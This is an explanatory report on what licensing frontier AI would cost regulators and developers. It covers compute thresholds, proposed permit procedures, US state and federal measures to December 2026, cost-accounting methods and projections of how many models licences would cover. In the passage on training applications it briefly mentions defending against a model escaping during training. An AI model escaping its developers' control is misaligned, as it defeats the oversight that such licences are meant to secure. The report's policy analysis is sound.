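# What licensing advanced AI would cost regulators and developers, compared with the cost of training

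## What an AI licence would require, and why its cost is disputed

An AI licence is permission that a company must hold before it may train, release or run an advanced AI model. Governments already license banks, airlines, power stations and drug makers, and since 2023 some researchers, legislators and company heads have proposed licensing the most capable AI systems too. Supporters want a regulator to look for danger before a company releases a model, or even before it trains one. Opponents expect paperwork, delay and an advantage for the large companies that can afford both. The cost of a licence would depend above all on which activities require one and how often a company must apply.

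### Training, FLOP and compute thresholds

The proposals concern "frontier" models, meaning those at or near the limit of what current AI can do. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides their development into three stages: a developer gathers thousands of specialised chips, trains the model on them, and then deploys it to users. The model starts as a structure filled with random numbers. Training adjusts these numbers using enormous amounts of data, until the model can write software or pass a bar exam.

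A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. It measures total work, not speed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10^21 FLOP and its GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times as much. A chip that performed 10^15 operations per second would take about 3,000 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, while 20,000 such chips running continuously would take about two months.

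Many rules use a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the amount of training compute above which they apply. Belfield concedes that regulating models by what they can do would be more direct. However, developers often discover a model's abilities only after training or even releasing it, whereas they know their compute budget in advance. Compute is therefore used as a rough proxy for danger. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that better data and algorithms can also produce leading performance, and calls for the definition to be refined over time.

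A regulator can use money, instead of compute or alongside it, to decide who needs a licence. It can also test a model's capabilities, but only once the model exists, so a capability test cannot determine who needs permission to begin training.

### Three things a government could license

A licence can cover a developer, a training run, or the release of a model. Anderljung and colleagues treat development and deployment as the two main stages for licensing, and add that a government could license "the activity or the entity" at either stage.

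Licensing the developer resembles licensing a bank. The company shows once that it has adequate security and risk management, and the regulator can later withdraw the licence. Licensing the training run has fewer precedents, though Anderljung and colleagues find some. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, undergo security checks and accept inspections. Release licences most resemble the approval of medicines, which a company may sell only after testing.

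A release licence alone would be the simplest to run. The argument for licensing earlier stages too is that thieves can steal a model, staff can use it internally, and the developer can give it to small groups of outside testers while it is officially still in development. Smith would also license the data centre. In his example, Microsoft would hold that licence, and OpenAI would apply for one licence to train a model there and another to deploy it. Each added stage closes a gap in oversight but also adds an application for a company to write and a regulator to review.

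Unlike registration, reporting, supervision and voluntary testing, a licence requires a company to wait for approval before it proceeds. Registration and reporting duties only oblige a company to inform the government, for instance that a large training run is about to start or that a serious incident has happened. Under supervision, an authority can fine a company for breaking safety standards but, as Anderljung and colleagues note, only after the breach. In voluntary testing, a developer gives government experts early access to a model, which it can refuse to do, at least in law.

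### One application, from filing to renewal

The Center for AI Policy, a research organisation in Washington, set out the procedure in unusual detail in a model law of April 2024, a text for legislators to borrow from. *RTFB*, by the commentator who writes as thezvi, reviews it section by section. The draft calls licences "permits" and requires four for each model in its "high-concern" tier: one for the hardware, one for training, one for holding the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and one for deployment.

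Before a company applies to train such a model, its research engineers have to set out the maximum compute, the schedule, the intended capabilities and why they think those capabilities are safe. They also have to predict how the model's abilities will develop during the run and say what they will do if the prediction fails, up to halting the run and telling the government. Security staff describe the defences against theft and against the model escaping during training. Lawyers would presumably assemble the application. Belfield imagines something similar, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, modelled on the "safety cases" that nuclear power plant operators submit.

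The company then files its application and pays a fee, the amount of which is not set in the draft. Makers of narrow tools, such as weather forecasting or fraud detection, could use a form of less than two pages. Three randomly chosen agency judges, who are human officials although the draft calls them "AI Judges", take the case. Private technical evaluators help them score the application against the agency's criteria. The judges have 60 days to decide, though according to the draft the agency may lack the capacity to meet that limit. They can approve the application, refuse it, ask for revisions or attach conditions, such as an outside audit, a test in which hired specialists try to break into the company's systems, a cap on compute, or insurance. A company that loses can appeal to a board, which may consider the matter afresh, and then to the courts.

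Regulatory work continues after training is approved. Smith wants developers to prove that they have run rigorous evaluations at regular intervals during training and again before deployment. Belfield would add usage reports from the largest data centres, auditors to read them and, eventually, inspectors to check on site that nobody has tampered with the chips. When the model is finished, the company submits a second application, for permission to deploy it. In Belfield's proposal, the regulator relies on independent tests at this stage and can require more testing, stronger safeguards or further training if the results fall short.

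Under the 2024 draft, permit renewal depends more on changes than on fixed dates. A company needs a new permit if it substantially changes the model, its group of users or its hardware. thezvi, who supported the draft's broad aims, saw a practical problem, because this meant "applying for a bunch of permits in the course of doing ordinary business". Whether that is tolerable would depend on how quickly officials approved trivial changes.

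A year later the Center changed the division of labour. Under its 2025 model law, independent private auditors would certify that a developer's safeguards are adequate (Center for AI Policy, 2025). A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audits and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. Private auditors would therefore do much of the technical work instead of government staff, and developers would presumably pay their fees. An estimate based only on the agency's budget would show a saving, even though most of the cost had moved to developers.

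### Who has proposed licensing

The idea of licensing AI reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for AI legislation that included a licensing regime for advanced models.

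Anderljung and colleagues, writing the same year, were more guarded. The group, which included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, held that licensing is warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They thought that licensing the models of 2023 could impose burdens out of proportion to the risk. They also wanted some preconditions met first, mainly agreed safety standards and a regulator with enough expertise to avoid depending on the companies it oversees. They suggested subsidies to limit compliance costs for smaller developers.

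The Center for AI Policy's 2025 text leaves out small developers by exempting anyone who spends less than $1 billion on training. Its 2024 text applied much more widely. It required monthly testing for models that used as little as 10^24 FLOP in their final training run, but required permits only for the tier above that.

### The law in December 2026

No licensing requirement for AI models has become federal law in the United States, and for some time the trend was away from one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that the strictest state proposals had failed while more modest ones, closer to what companies already did, had passed. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP of compute costing at least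 $100 million. California's later SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 became law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), describes the three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

| Measure | Aimed at | Main requirements | Must the developer wait for approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 FLOP, from developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | No |
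| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | As in California, plus a compulsory evaluation by a third party | No |
| EU AI Act, upper tier | General-purpose models of at least 10^25 FLOP, and others that the European AI Office designates | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce risks, report incidents, keep the model secure | No |
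| Executive Order 14409 | Models that the National Security Agency designates | Voluntary access for the government before release | Not under the order |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Advanced models | Government approval before release | Yes |

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order's official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that nothing in that part authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks rather than a compute threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based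 Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official both sets and applies the standard. It proposes outside assessors, but acknowledges that they would add time and expense.

It is unclear how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, ARI (2026), wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases" on criteria it had not specified. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to one of its Claude models. If ARI is right, developers already face some of the delay that a licence would cause, without the deadline or appeal that a statute could provide.

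Congress has begun to consider firmer measures. A June discussion draft, summarised in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), covered only disclosure, incident reports and a form of third-party audit. By September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, was reporting on a Senate draft that would let the government stop unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, an actual licensing bill, followed in the first week of December. It would require approval before the release of an advanced model and, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The bill has been introduced but has not advanced further.

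The draft SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act would give the government power to block dangerous models. With that power alone, a release goes ahead unless the government intervenes, whereas a slow regulator delays every release if the law requires approval. The distinction is less clear in the SAFE draft, which would also place government evaluators inside companies to test models before deployment. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the SAFE draft's measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

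### The claim that the cost is small

Belfield argues that "compliance costs would be a small fraction of the overall cost of development", though he gives no figure. He reasons that an organisation that can pay for a frontier training run can probably also pay for scrutiny of it, and that only a few companies are capable of such runs, each doing one or two a year. He adds that developers already assess risks when they plan an expensive run, so meeting best practice and sharing the assessment with a government "would not represent a significant additional burden".

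AI regulation looks more expensive when its costs are added together. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* warns that AI laws could cost billions of dollars across the economy, though it also calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". AEI and Belfield could both be right, because AEI is considering many laws and a great many firms, most of which will never train a frontier model, while Belfield is comparing one kind of rule with the budgets of a handful of very rich developers.

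Belfield's claim could still be wrong, first because it is unclear which costs to count. Preparing an application takes staff time, but securing a model against a hostile state's intelligence service requires new buildings, new equipment and different working habits. Belfield expects security standards to tighten towards that level of protection, and he reported in 2024 that no company yet met the third of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. If a licence requires the fifth level, someone must decide whether to count that expense as part of the licence or as something the company should have paid for anyway. The total also depends on the number of applications. One or two training runs a year could lead to many more filings if the law requires four permits per model and a new one for each substantial change.

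The licence's share of the cost also depends on which costs are counted. Belfield refers to the overall cost of development, which includes failed experiments and salaries as well as the run that produced the released model, so the share is smaller than it would be against that final run alone. The threshold matters as much. An exemption below $1 billion of training spending, as in the Center's 2025 text, makes the claim that the share is small largely true by definition. For a run that cost a hundredth as much, the same application would take a hundred times the share.

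The last difficulty is that a count of staff hours leaves out the time spent waiting for a decision. The 2024 model law allows 60 days for each application, and the executive order allows up to 30 for its voluntary review. Paperwork takes up a smaller share of the budget when a model is more expensive, which supports Belfield's argument. But delays may weaken it, since the developer with the most expensive model is likely to lose the most for each week that its release is delayed.

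## Deciding which costs to count, and the basic formula

Governments have long estimated what their paperwork costs, and their methods apply to an AI licence with little change. Most of the disagreement is over which costs to count. For example, a company might already choose to test each new model before release to see whether the model could help someone break into computer networks. A licensing law then requires the company to document the test for the regulator and repeat it to an official standard.

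### Four kinds of cost in one test

The original test is a business-as-usual cost: the company would have run it without the law, so it adds nothing to the cost of the licence. The *Regulatory Burden Measurement Framework* (2026), official guidance from Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, gives the example of a law that requires airports to have a perimeter fence. If airports would normally build fences, the law may add no burden.

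PM&C defines an administrative cost as one that a company incurs mainly to demonstrate compliance. Documenting the test, writing the application and keeping records are all administrative costs.

Repeating the test is harder to classify. Substantive compliance costs are what a company spends to achieve the outcome a law is meant to produce, for instance on equipment or staff training, and the cost of a second, stricter safety test seems to be one of them. PM&C nevertheless lists "costs of conducting tests" as administrative. By contrast, the European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025) does not count the expense as administrative if a business must submit a product to a test to get an authorisation. That leaves it among "adjustment costs", the EU's term for substantive compliance costs. The EU's classification suits an AI licence better, because a repeated test takes up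 engineers and chips, and a stricter standard would make it more expensive even if the paperwork stayed the same.

If the company has to hold back its model while it repeats the test and the regulator decides, it also bears a delay cost. PM&C counts the time a company needs to complete its application and the time the regulator takes to answer, but only to the extent that they hold the company up. In its example, approval takes six months and the product is ready after four, so the delay is two months. The EU toolbox puts waiting time under "hassle costs", which officials mostly don't analyse. An estimate that follows the toolbox could therefore omit what may be the largest cost of a licence to a leading developer.

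The regulator also bears a cost, because its staff have to read the company's document and check the repeated test. The Commission calls this an enforcement cost and includes in it setting up a licensing system, handling applications and carrying out inspections. PM&C leaves the government's costs out of its burden table and has officials report them elsewhere in the analysis. The Commission also notes that a flexible rule may cost companies less but the authority more, because checking compliance then takes more professional judgement. A licence that let each developer design its own safety tests would probably have that effect.

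If licence fees pay the regulator's staff, an estimate that adds the fees to the salaries counts the same money twice. PM&C leaves fees out of its measure, while the Commission includes them in a company's compliance costs. Either can be right, because a fee is a cost to the company that pays it but only a transfer of money for the country as a whole.

### The Standard Cost Model

With the categories settled, the calculation is simple. The Standard Cost Model, which several governments use for administrative costs and which extends easily to the others, works out each task separately and adds up the results:

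Added cost per year = sum over all tasks of [(hours × hourly cost + outside fees) × firms × times per year] − business-as-usual cost

Suppose five developers each release two models a year and an hour of staff time costs $150. The figures in this table are invented to show the method.

| Task | Cost each time | Cost per year (10 times) | Business as usual | Added by the licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
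| Original test | 400 hours = $60,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 | $0 |
| Documenting it | 100 hours = $15,000 | $150,000 | $60,000 | $90,000 |
| Repeating it to the official standard | 300 hours + $100,000 laboratory fee = $145,000 | $1,450,000 | $0 | $1,450,000 |

The business-as-usual figure for documentation assumes that each company would have spent 40 hours on an internal report anyway. Altogether, the licence adds $1.54 million a year. The administrative cost is $90,000 of that under the EU's definition and the full $1.54 million under Australia's, about 17 times as much for the same work. Anyone who quotes an "administrative cost" of licensing therefore needs to state whether it includes testing.

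The hourly cost should include more than wages. The Commission adds 25% to gross pay by default for overheads such as premises and IT equipment. PM&C multiplies the wage by 1.75, which also covers payroll tax and pension contributions. An employee who earns $100 an hour therefore costs $125 an hour by the Commission's method and $175 by PM&C's.

One-off costs need separate treatment. If each of the five developers in the example had to spend 2,000 hours building the software for the official test, the total would be $1.5 million. PM&C spreads start-up costs over ten years by default, which gives $150,000 a year. But ten years is a long time for an AI test to stay in use. If the regulator replaced its standard every two years, the same work would cost $750,000 a year.

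Business-as-usual cost is the input most open to argument. Belfield's case that licensing is cheap rests partly on his view that developers already assess the risks of an expensive training run. But work that resembles a requirement seldom satisfies it completely. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2024) estimated the cost of compulsory cybersecurity audits. California's economists assumed that a firm already using a recognised security framework would save 30%, which reduced the cost for a firm with revenue above $1 billion from $362,500 to $253,750. They had no data on the saving, so they also tried 10% and 50%. A developer with a good testing programme might likewise find that most of the official test was still extra work.

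Business as usual can also include work that other laws already require. The Commission imagines a company that must already report its carbon dioxide emissions under national rules when an EU law extends the duty to other greenhouse gases. Officials might then count 60% of the reporting cost as business as usual. Similarly, an AI licence would appear to cost less if an earlier law already required testing, even though developers would end up doing the same work. The EU's version of the formula also subtracts the cost of any duties that a new law abolishes, which would matter if a federal licence replaced state reporting rules.

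The Standard Cost Model omits whatever companies do in response to a rule beyond complying with it. The UK government's *Technical annex administrative burden reduction*, which uses the model, counts the time businesses spend on forms but leaves out second-order effects such as changes in behaviour. If a company abandoned an AI model because it expected to be refused a licence, it would file no application and add nothing to the total.

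### Burden hours in the United States

US agencies make a similar calculation in hours. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires them to estimate the burden of collecting information from the public. The Congressional Research Service's *The Paperwork Reduction Act and Federal Collections of Information* describes this burden as a function of the number of respondents, how often they respond and how long each response takes. In the example, documentation comes to 100 hours × 5 companies × 2 models, or 1,000 burden hours a year before any deduction.

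The repeated test would probably count too. The regulations, eCFR's *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (1995), define burden as the time, effort and money that people spend to "generate, maintain, retain, or disclose" information for an agency, and a company that runs a test for the regulator is generating information. The test may not count if government staff run it themselves, because the regulations generally don't treat facts that officials gather by direct observation as information. Moving the test from the company's laboratory to the government's could therefore lower the official burden without reducing the cost of the test.

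The agency may leave out business-as-usual work only if it demonstrates that the work is "usual and customary". Similarly, if a state already demands the same information, the federal requirement still counts as a burden, except to the extent that the agency shows the state would have demanded it anyway. A federal AI regulator therefore could not leave out the cost of its reporting requirements just because California already requires the same information.

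The Act applies to requests that go to ten or more persons. It would still cover a licensing rule even if fewer than ten companies needed a licence to train a frontier model, because the regulations treat any reporting or record-keeping requirement in a rule of general applicability as meeting the ten-person threshold.

*A guide to the Paperwork Reduction Act*, from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews federal rules, explains how agencies should make the estimate. They divide staff into four groups, from clerical workers to executives, and use wages that include benefits. They enter outside lawyers and consultants as a lump sum, and report one-time costs separately from recurring ones. Agencies should also consult a representative sample of those who must respond. For a frontier AI licence they could consult every developer, though each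 would have reason to give a high figure.

EU officials estimate the burden in money instead, for a "normally efficient" business, and assume that every business complies. The estimate has political consequences because, under a policy called "one in, one out", the Commission offsets new administrative burdens by cutting existing ones in the same policy area. The policy does not cover adjustment costs. In the invented example, if an EU licence required the repeated test, officials would have to cut $90,000 of other paperwork but would not have to offset the $1.45 million of testing.

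### A worked case: California's privacy rule

The 2024 California assessment covered a package of privacy rules that, according to FPF (2025), began to apply in January 2026. One rule requires businesses to assess the risks of handling personal information in certain ways, such as selling it. The assessment has little to do with frontier AI, but officials published enough of their working for anyone to follow it.

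According to AEI, the state's economists talked to people in the industry and estimated 120 hours of work per firm in the first year. They did not know how clerks, compliance officers and lawyers would divide the work, so they averaged the three wages ($25.91, $42.67 and $100.61) to get $56.40 an hour. The cost per firm is then 120 × $56.40, or $6,768.

The 120 hours cover only the part of a risk assessment that the CPPA attributed to the new rule, which was mostly organising and recording information. The CPPA acknowledged that a complete assessment typically takes several employees months, but it argued that existing law already required businesses to know what data they used and what harm it might do.

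How many firms the rule would affect was much less certain. The CPPA put the number of businesses under California's privacy law at 52,326 but could not tell how many of them would need a risk assessment, so it tried three shares:

| Share of covered firms affected | Firms | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13,082 | $89 million |
| 50% | 26,163 | $177 million |
| 100% | 52,326 | $354 million |

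Even the count of 52,326 businesses was doubtful. More than half were smaller businesses in sectors that might trade in personal data, and the CPPA counted all of them. It conceded that if businesses with fewer than five employees never handled enough data to qualify, this group would shrink from about 27,000 to 5,541. That change alone would cut the highest total to roughly $209 million. In comments published by the California Chamber of Commerce, CMC (2024) argued that the count was too low because it left out tens of thousands of companies from other states that sell to Californians.

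The hourly cost of $56.40 is also open to challenge, because it is an average wage with nothing added for overheads. Will Rinehart, who wrote the AEI analysis, points out that many small firms would have to hire consultants. At a market rate of $148 an hour, the cost per firm rises to $17,760. He also objects to the state averaging its three scenarios into a single figure of $207 million, and would rather plan for every covered firm having to comply.

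The number of firms affects the total cost of an AI licence more than any of this. Suppose a licence took each company 12,000 hours, 100 times as many as the privacy assessment, and 15 developers needed one. At the same hourly rate, the total would be about $10 million, less than 3% of California's highest figure. It would reach the billions that AEI warns about only if the threshold were low enough to include thousands more developers.

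### Asking language models for the hours

Rinehart suspected that official estimates of compliance hours were too low, and so asked the language models ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to play a compliance officer and estimate the time a company would need. The questions covered the California rules and a proposed federal reporting rule for developers of advanced AI. AEI published the results in March 2025.

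| Hours per firm | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessment, first year | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California risk assessment, each later year | 18–36 | 40–150 | 150–240 |
| Federal AI reporting rule, first year | 333 | 280 | Claude 1,140; Grok 380 |

At least for the first year, the estimates don't fully support Rinehart's conclusion that officials were systematically underestimating the work. For the federal rule, ChatGPT's first-year figure was below the official one and Grok's was only 14% above it, while Claude's was about four times ChatGPT's. The figures for later years agree better, and all three models' estimates of continuing work on the California rule were higher than the state's.

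None of the models had a company's time records, and Rinehart did not compare their answers with any. The models may also have been estimating something different from what the officials estimated. California's 120 hours left out work that existing law already required, and a model playing a compliance officer might well count the whole assessment. For the federal rule, Rinehart got 333 hours by dividing the government's total of 5,000 hours by 15 companies, but the government had expected "between zero and 15". With five companies, the same total would give 1,000 hours each, close to Claude's answer.

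Rinehart calls all these estimates "heroic" and treats the models' answers as a gut check, which seems about right. The answers can help an analyst notice tasks missing from an official list. More capable models would probably produce better lists, but estimating how long each task takes would still require records of the time people actually spent.

### How accurate official forecasts are

A cost forecast can be checked later against what companies spent. AEI reports that US agencies have little process for validating a burden estimate once they have begun to collect the information. The GAO's *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018), a review by Congress's audit office, found that the agencies it examined mostly estimated hours from existing data, such as past experience, which agencies would not have for a new AI licence.

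According to AEI's summary, the GAO found large mistakes in the agencies' estimates. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Of 200 estimates, 76 gave hours without converting them to money. Because the errors went in both directions, they give no reason to adjust an estimate of licensing costs by a standard percentage. They also arose because the agencies failed to check their own work, not because careful forecasts turned out wrong. Mistakes this large are a good reason to publish each input separately, so that outsiders can find an error in the hours or the number of firms.

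Even a careful cost forecast can be wrong because the rule changes after the forecast is made. In May 2025 the CPPA narrowed its whole package of rules. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025), the projected ten-year cost fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) puts the first-year saving at about $2.25 billion, or 64%. The CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons* shows that the agency also shortened the risk assessment and let businesses reuse assessments prepared under other laws. The estimate of $6,768 per firm therefore applies to an earlier, more demanding draft. It is probably higher than what businesses spend today, but much of the gap would come from the redrafting. An AI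 licensing bill could change just as much between its introduction and the first license application.

### When a US agency must weigh costs against benefits

A burden estimate covers only costs. Federal agencies must also weigh costs against benefits for their largest rules, broadly those that affect the economy by at least $100 million in any one year. President Biden doubled that threshold in 2023, and President Trump restored the lower figure in 2025. Congress could pass a licensing law without such an analysis, but the agency that wrote the detailed rules would have to do one if their effects were large enough.

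Paperwork alone would be unlikely to bring an AI licence over the threshold. With 15 developers, each would have to spend about $6.7 million a year on paperwork to reach it. However, the test counts all economic effects, including benefits, so a few weeks' delay to a leading model might be enough. States have their own thresholds. California, for example, requires a full assessment when a rule's impact exceeds $50 million, according to the CPPA's *Economic Impact Statement*.

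The agency sends its draft rule and analysis to OIRA, which can press for changes before the agency publishes the proposal for public comment. Companies can later challenge the final rule in court, where judges may strike it down as "arbitrary and capricious". Judges have usually accepted debatable assumptions if the agency gave a reason for them. An agency that could explain why it counted 15 developers, or why it treated a safety test as business as usual, would therefore be in a much stronger position than one that published only a total.

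## Counting the companies and applications a licence would cover

For California's privacy rule, the most uncertain input was the number of firms. An AI licence would cover far fewer firms, but each might have to apply several times a year. The yearly number of applications comes from a short formula:

Applications per year = (developers covered × new covered models per developer × filings per model) + renewals + applications for major changes

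If four developers each train two covered models a year, and the law requires one licence to train a model and another to release it, they will file 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 applications a year. Annual renewal of each developer's company licence would add 4 applications, and reapplying once for each model after a major change would add 8, for a total of 28.

When legislators write the law, they decide how many filings each model needs and set the rules on renewals and changes. The number of developers and models covered depends on the industry and on the trigger, the test that decides whether a model needs a licence.

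### What counts as a model

*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, counts one model for each new training run. It does not separately count versions that developers make by training a finished model further to improve its skills, which is called post-training. For instance, it counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3.

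A regulator might want to review both pretraining and post-training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before post-training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities. A law that ignored post-training might require one application for all three versions, while one that treated each improvement as a major change would require three.

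Epoch's database contains only publicly known models, so it leaves out abandoned runs and models kept for internal use, both of which a training licence would cover. On the other hand, the database covers models worldwide, whereas an American training licence would presumably apply only to runs in the United States.

Epoch's figures are also running totals. It projected 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, which implies that about 20 models would have needed a new licence during 2026.

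### How many models and developers each trigger covers

To project how many models will exceed 10^26 FLOP, Epoch first estimates the largest training run of each future year from spending on chips, the computing power each dollar buys and the length of the run. It then assumes that other models will use roughly the same fractions of the largest run's compute as they have since 2010. The first model in the database above the threshold was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch projects a total of 235 by 2030 if past trends continue. Its conservative case, in which investment levels off, gives 10 models by 2027 and 61 by 2030. Its aggressive case, in which the largest cluster of chips costs about $1 trillion by 2030, gives 80 models by 2027 and 528 by 2030.

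No full count seems to have appeared since then, but Our World in Data, which publishes charts of Epoch's data, gave a partial one in December 2026. The highest estimate was about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The seven models with the highest estimates, presumably all above 10^26, came from four companies: OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that where a developer publishes nothing, Epoch can sometimes work out the compute from the chips used and how heavily the developer used them. But about half of the notable models in the database have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones, so four developers is a minimum. The US government's earlier guess of zero to 15 companies for its reporting rule still looks reasonable.

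A threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which the EU uses for its upper tier, covers more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. The forecast counts models rather than licence applications, which the EU does not require, but it suggests dozens of new models a year.

Revenue is a poor trigger on its own, because thousands of companies with revenue above $500 million have nothing to do with frontier AI. California therefore combines it with the 10^26 threshold. The revenue condition probably excludes few developers at present, since the companies that can afford such training runs tend to be very large. It would exclude more if smaller companies could later afford them too. However, a well-funded start-up can train a frontier model before it earns much, and so fall outside the rule. Investors valued xAI at $24 billion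 in May 2024, when it was about a year old and its revenue was presumably far below $500 million.

There is no count to report for a capability trigger, because the National Security Agency's test under Executive Order 14409 is classified and outsiders cannot work out how many models would fail it. Even a developer may be unsure about its own model. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of improvement in AI capabilities. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two documents that the company issued a day apart in November 2026. In one, Anthropic stated that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In the other, it stated that the company had met it, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible, but a licensing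 law with the same threshold would have to specify whether a developer in that position must apply.

| Trigger | Models | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | About 30 in total by the start of 2027 (range 10 to 80), projected in 2025 | At least 4 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 103 to 306 in total by the end of 2028, projected in 2025 | No count, but at least as many as for 10^26 |
| 10^26 FLOP and revenue of $500 million | No separate count, but no more than for 10^26 alone | Probably about 5 |
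| Tested capability | No public count | No public count |

### Why the count drifts

A threshold that covers a handful of companies when a law passes may cover many more a few years later. Two reports from 2024 estimated how quickly the number would grow.

In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, projected that the most advanced models would become so expensive that only a few companies could build them. But he also expected the cost of reaching any given level of capability to fall about 1,000-fold in five years, so that many others would soon match what the leaders had done before.

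Salvador applied Scharre's figures to a licensing threshold in *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models much as the US aviation authority approves aircraft. Training a model with the capabilities implied by 10^26 FLOP cost over $150 million at the time. Salvador expected the cost to fall to $1 million by 2028 and below $100,000 before 2030. He thought that if the regulator kept the same threshold, it would end up "regulating any actor with even a few chips at its disposal".

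That conclusion does not follow for a threshold fixed in FLOP, because the projected fall in cost has two causes that affect the count in opposite ways. According to research Salvador cites, computing power per dollar doubles about every two years, while better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. Over five years, hardware makes training about 5.7 times cheaper and algorithms make it about 181 times cheaper. Multiplying the two gives Scharre's factor of 1,000.

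Only the hardware improvement makes a run of 10^26 FLOP cheaper. It would cut the price by a factor of four between 2024 and 2028, from $150 million to about $38 million, which is still far more than a company with a few chips could afford. Over the same period, better algorithms would reduce the compute needed to match the 2024 model by a factor of 64, to about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The $1 million model of 2028 would then fall below both the 10^26 threshold and the EU's 10^25, so its developer would not need a licence. Salvador's worry about tiny developers applies to a law with a capability trigger, because a model that met the trigger would need a licence however little it cost to train.

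Even so, more companies will cross a fixed compute threshold as computation becomes cheaper and chips more plentiful. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that global capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it would grow more than a hundredfold in four years. The number of very large training runs need not grow as fast, because much of the new capacity goes to running models for users.

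Later evidence suggests the 2024 projections were, if anything, too cautious about algorithms. An eight-month halving time is a 2.8-fold gain each year, whereas *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold. With the same hardware trend, a sixfold gain would bring Salvador's cost down to $1 million around the end of 2026, about a year earlier than projected. This is an extrapolation, not the reported price of a run. Scharre's expectation of a few very large companies at the frontier has held up well so far, since four such companies account for the seven largest known runs.

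### Frontier models below the threshold

If algorithms improve that quickly, even a leading model might need less than 10^26 FLOP. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had already trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The figure includes post-training, according to a discussion on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). Another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, because the statement covers only "most" models.

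Outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude. If other developers are similarly efficient, Epoch's projection of 30 models may be too high. If so, a licence required at 10^26 FLOP would produce fewer applications than expected. It would also cost less to run, partly because some of the models it was meant to cover would fall below the threshold.

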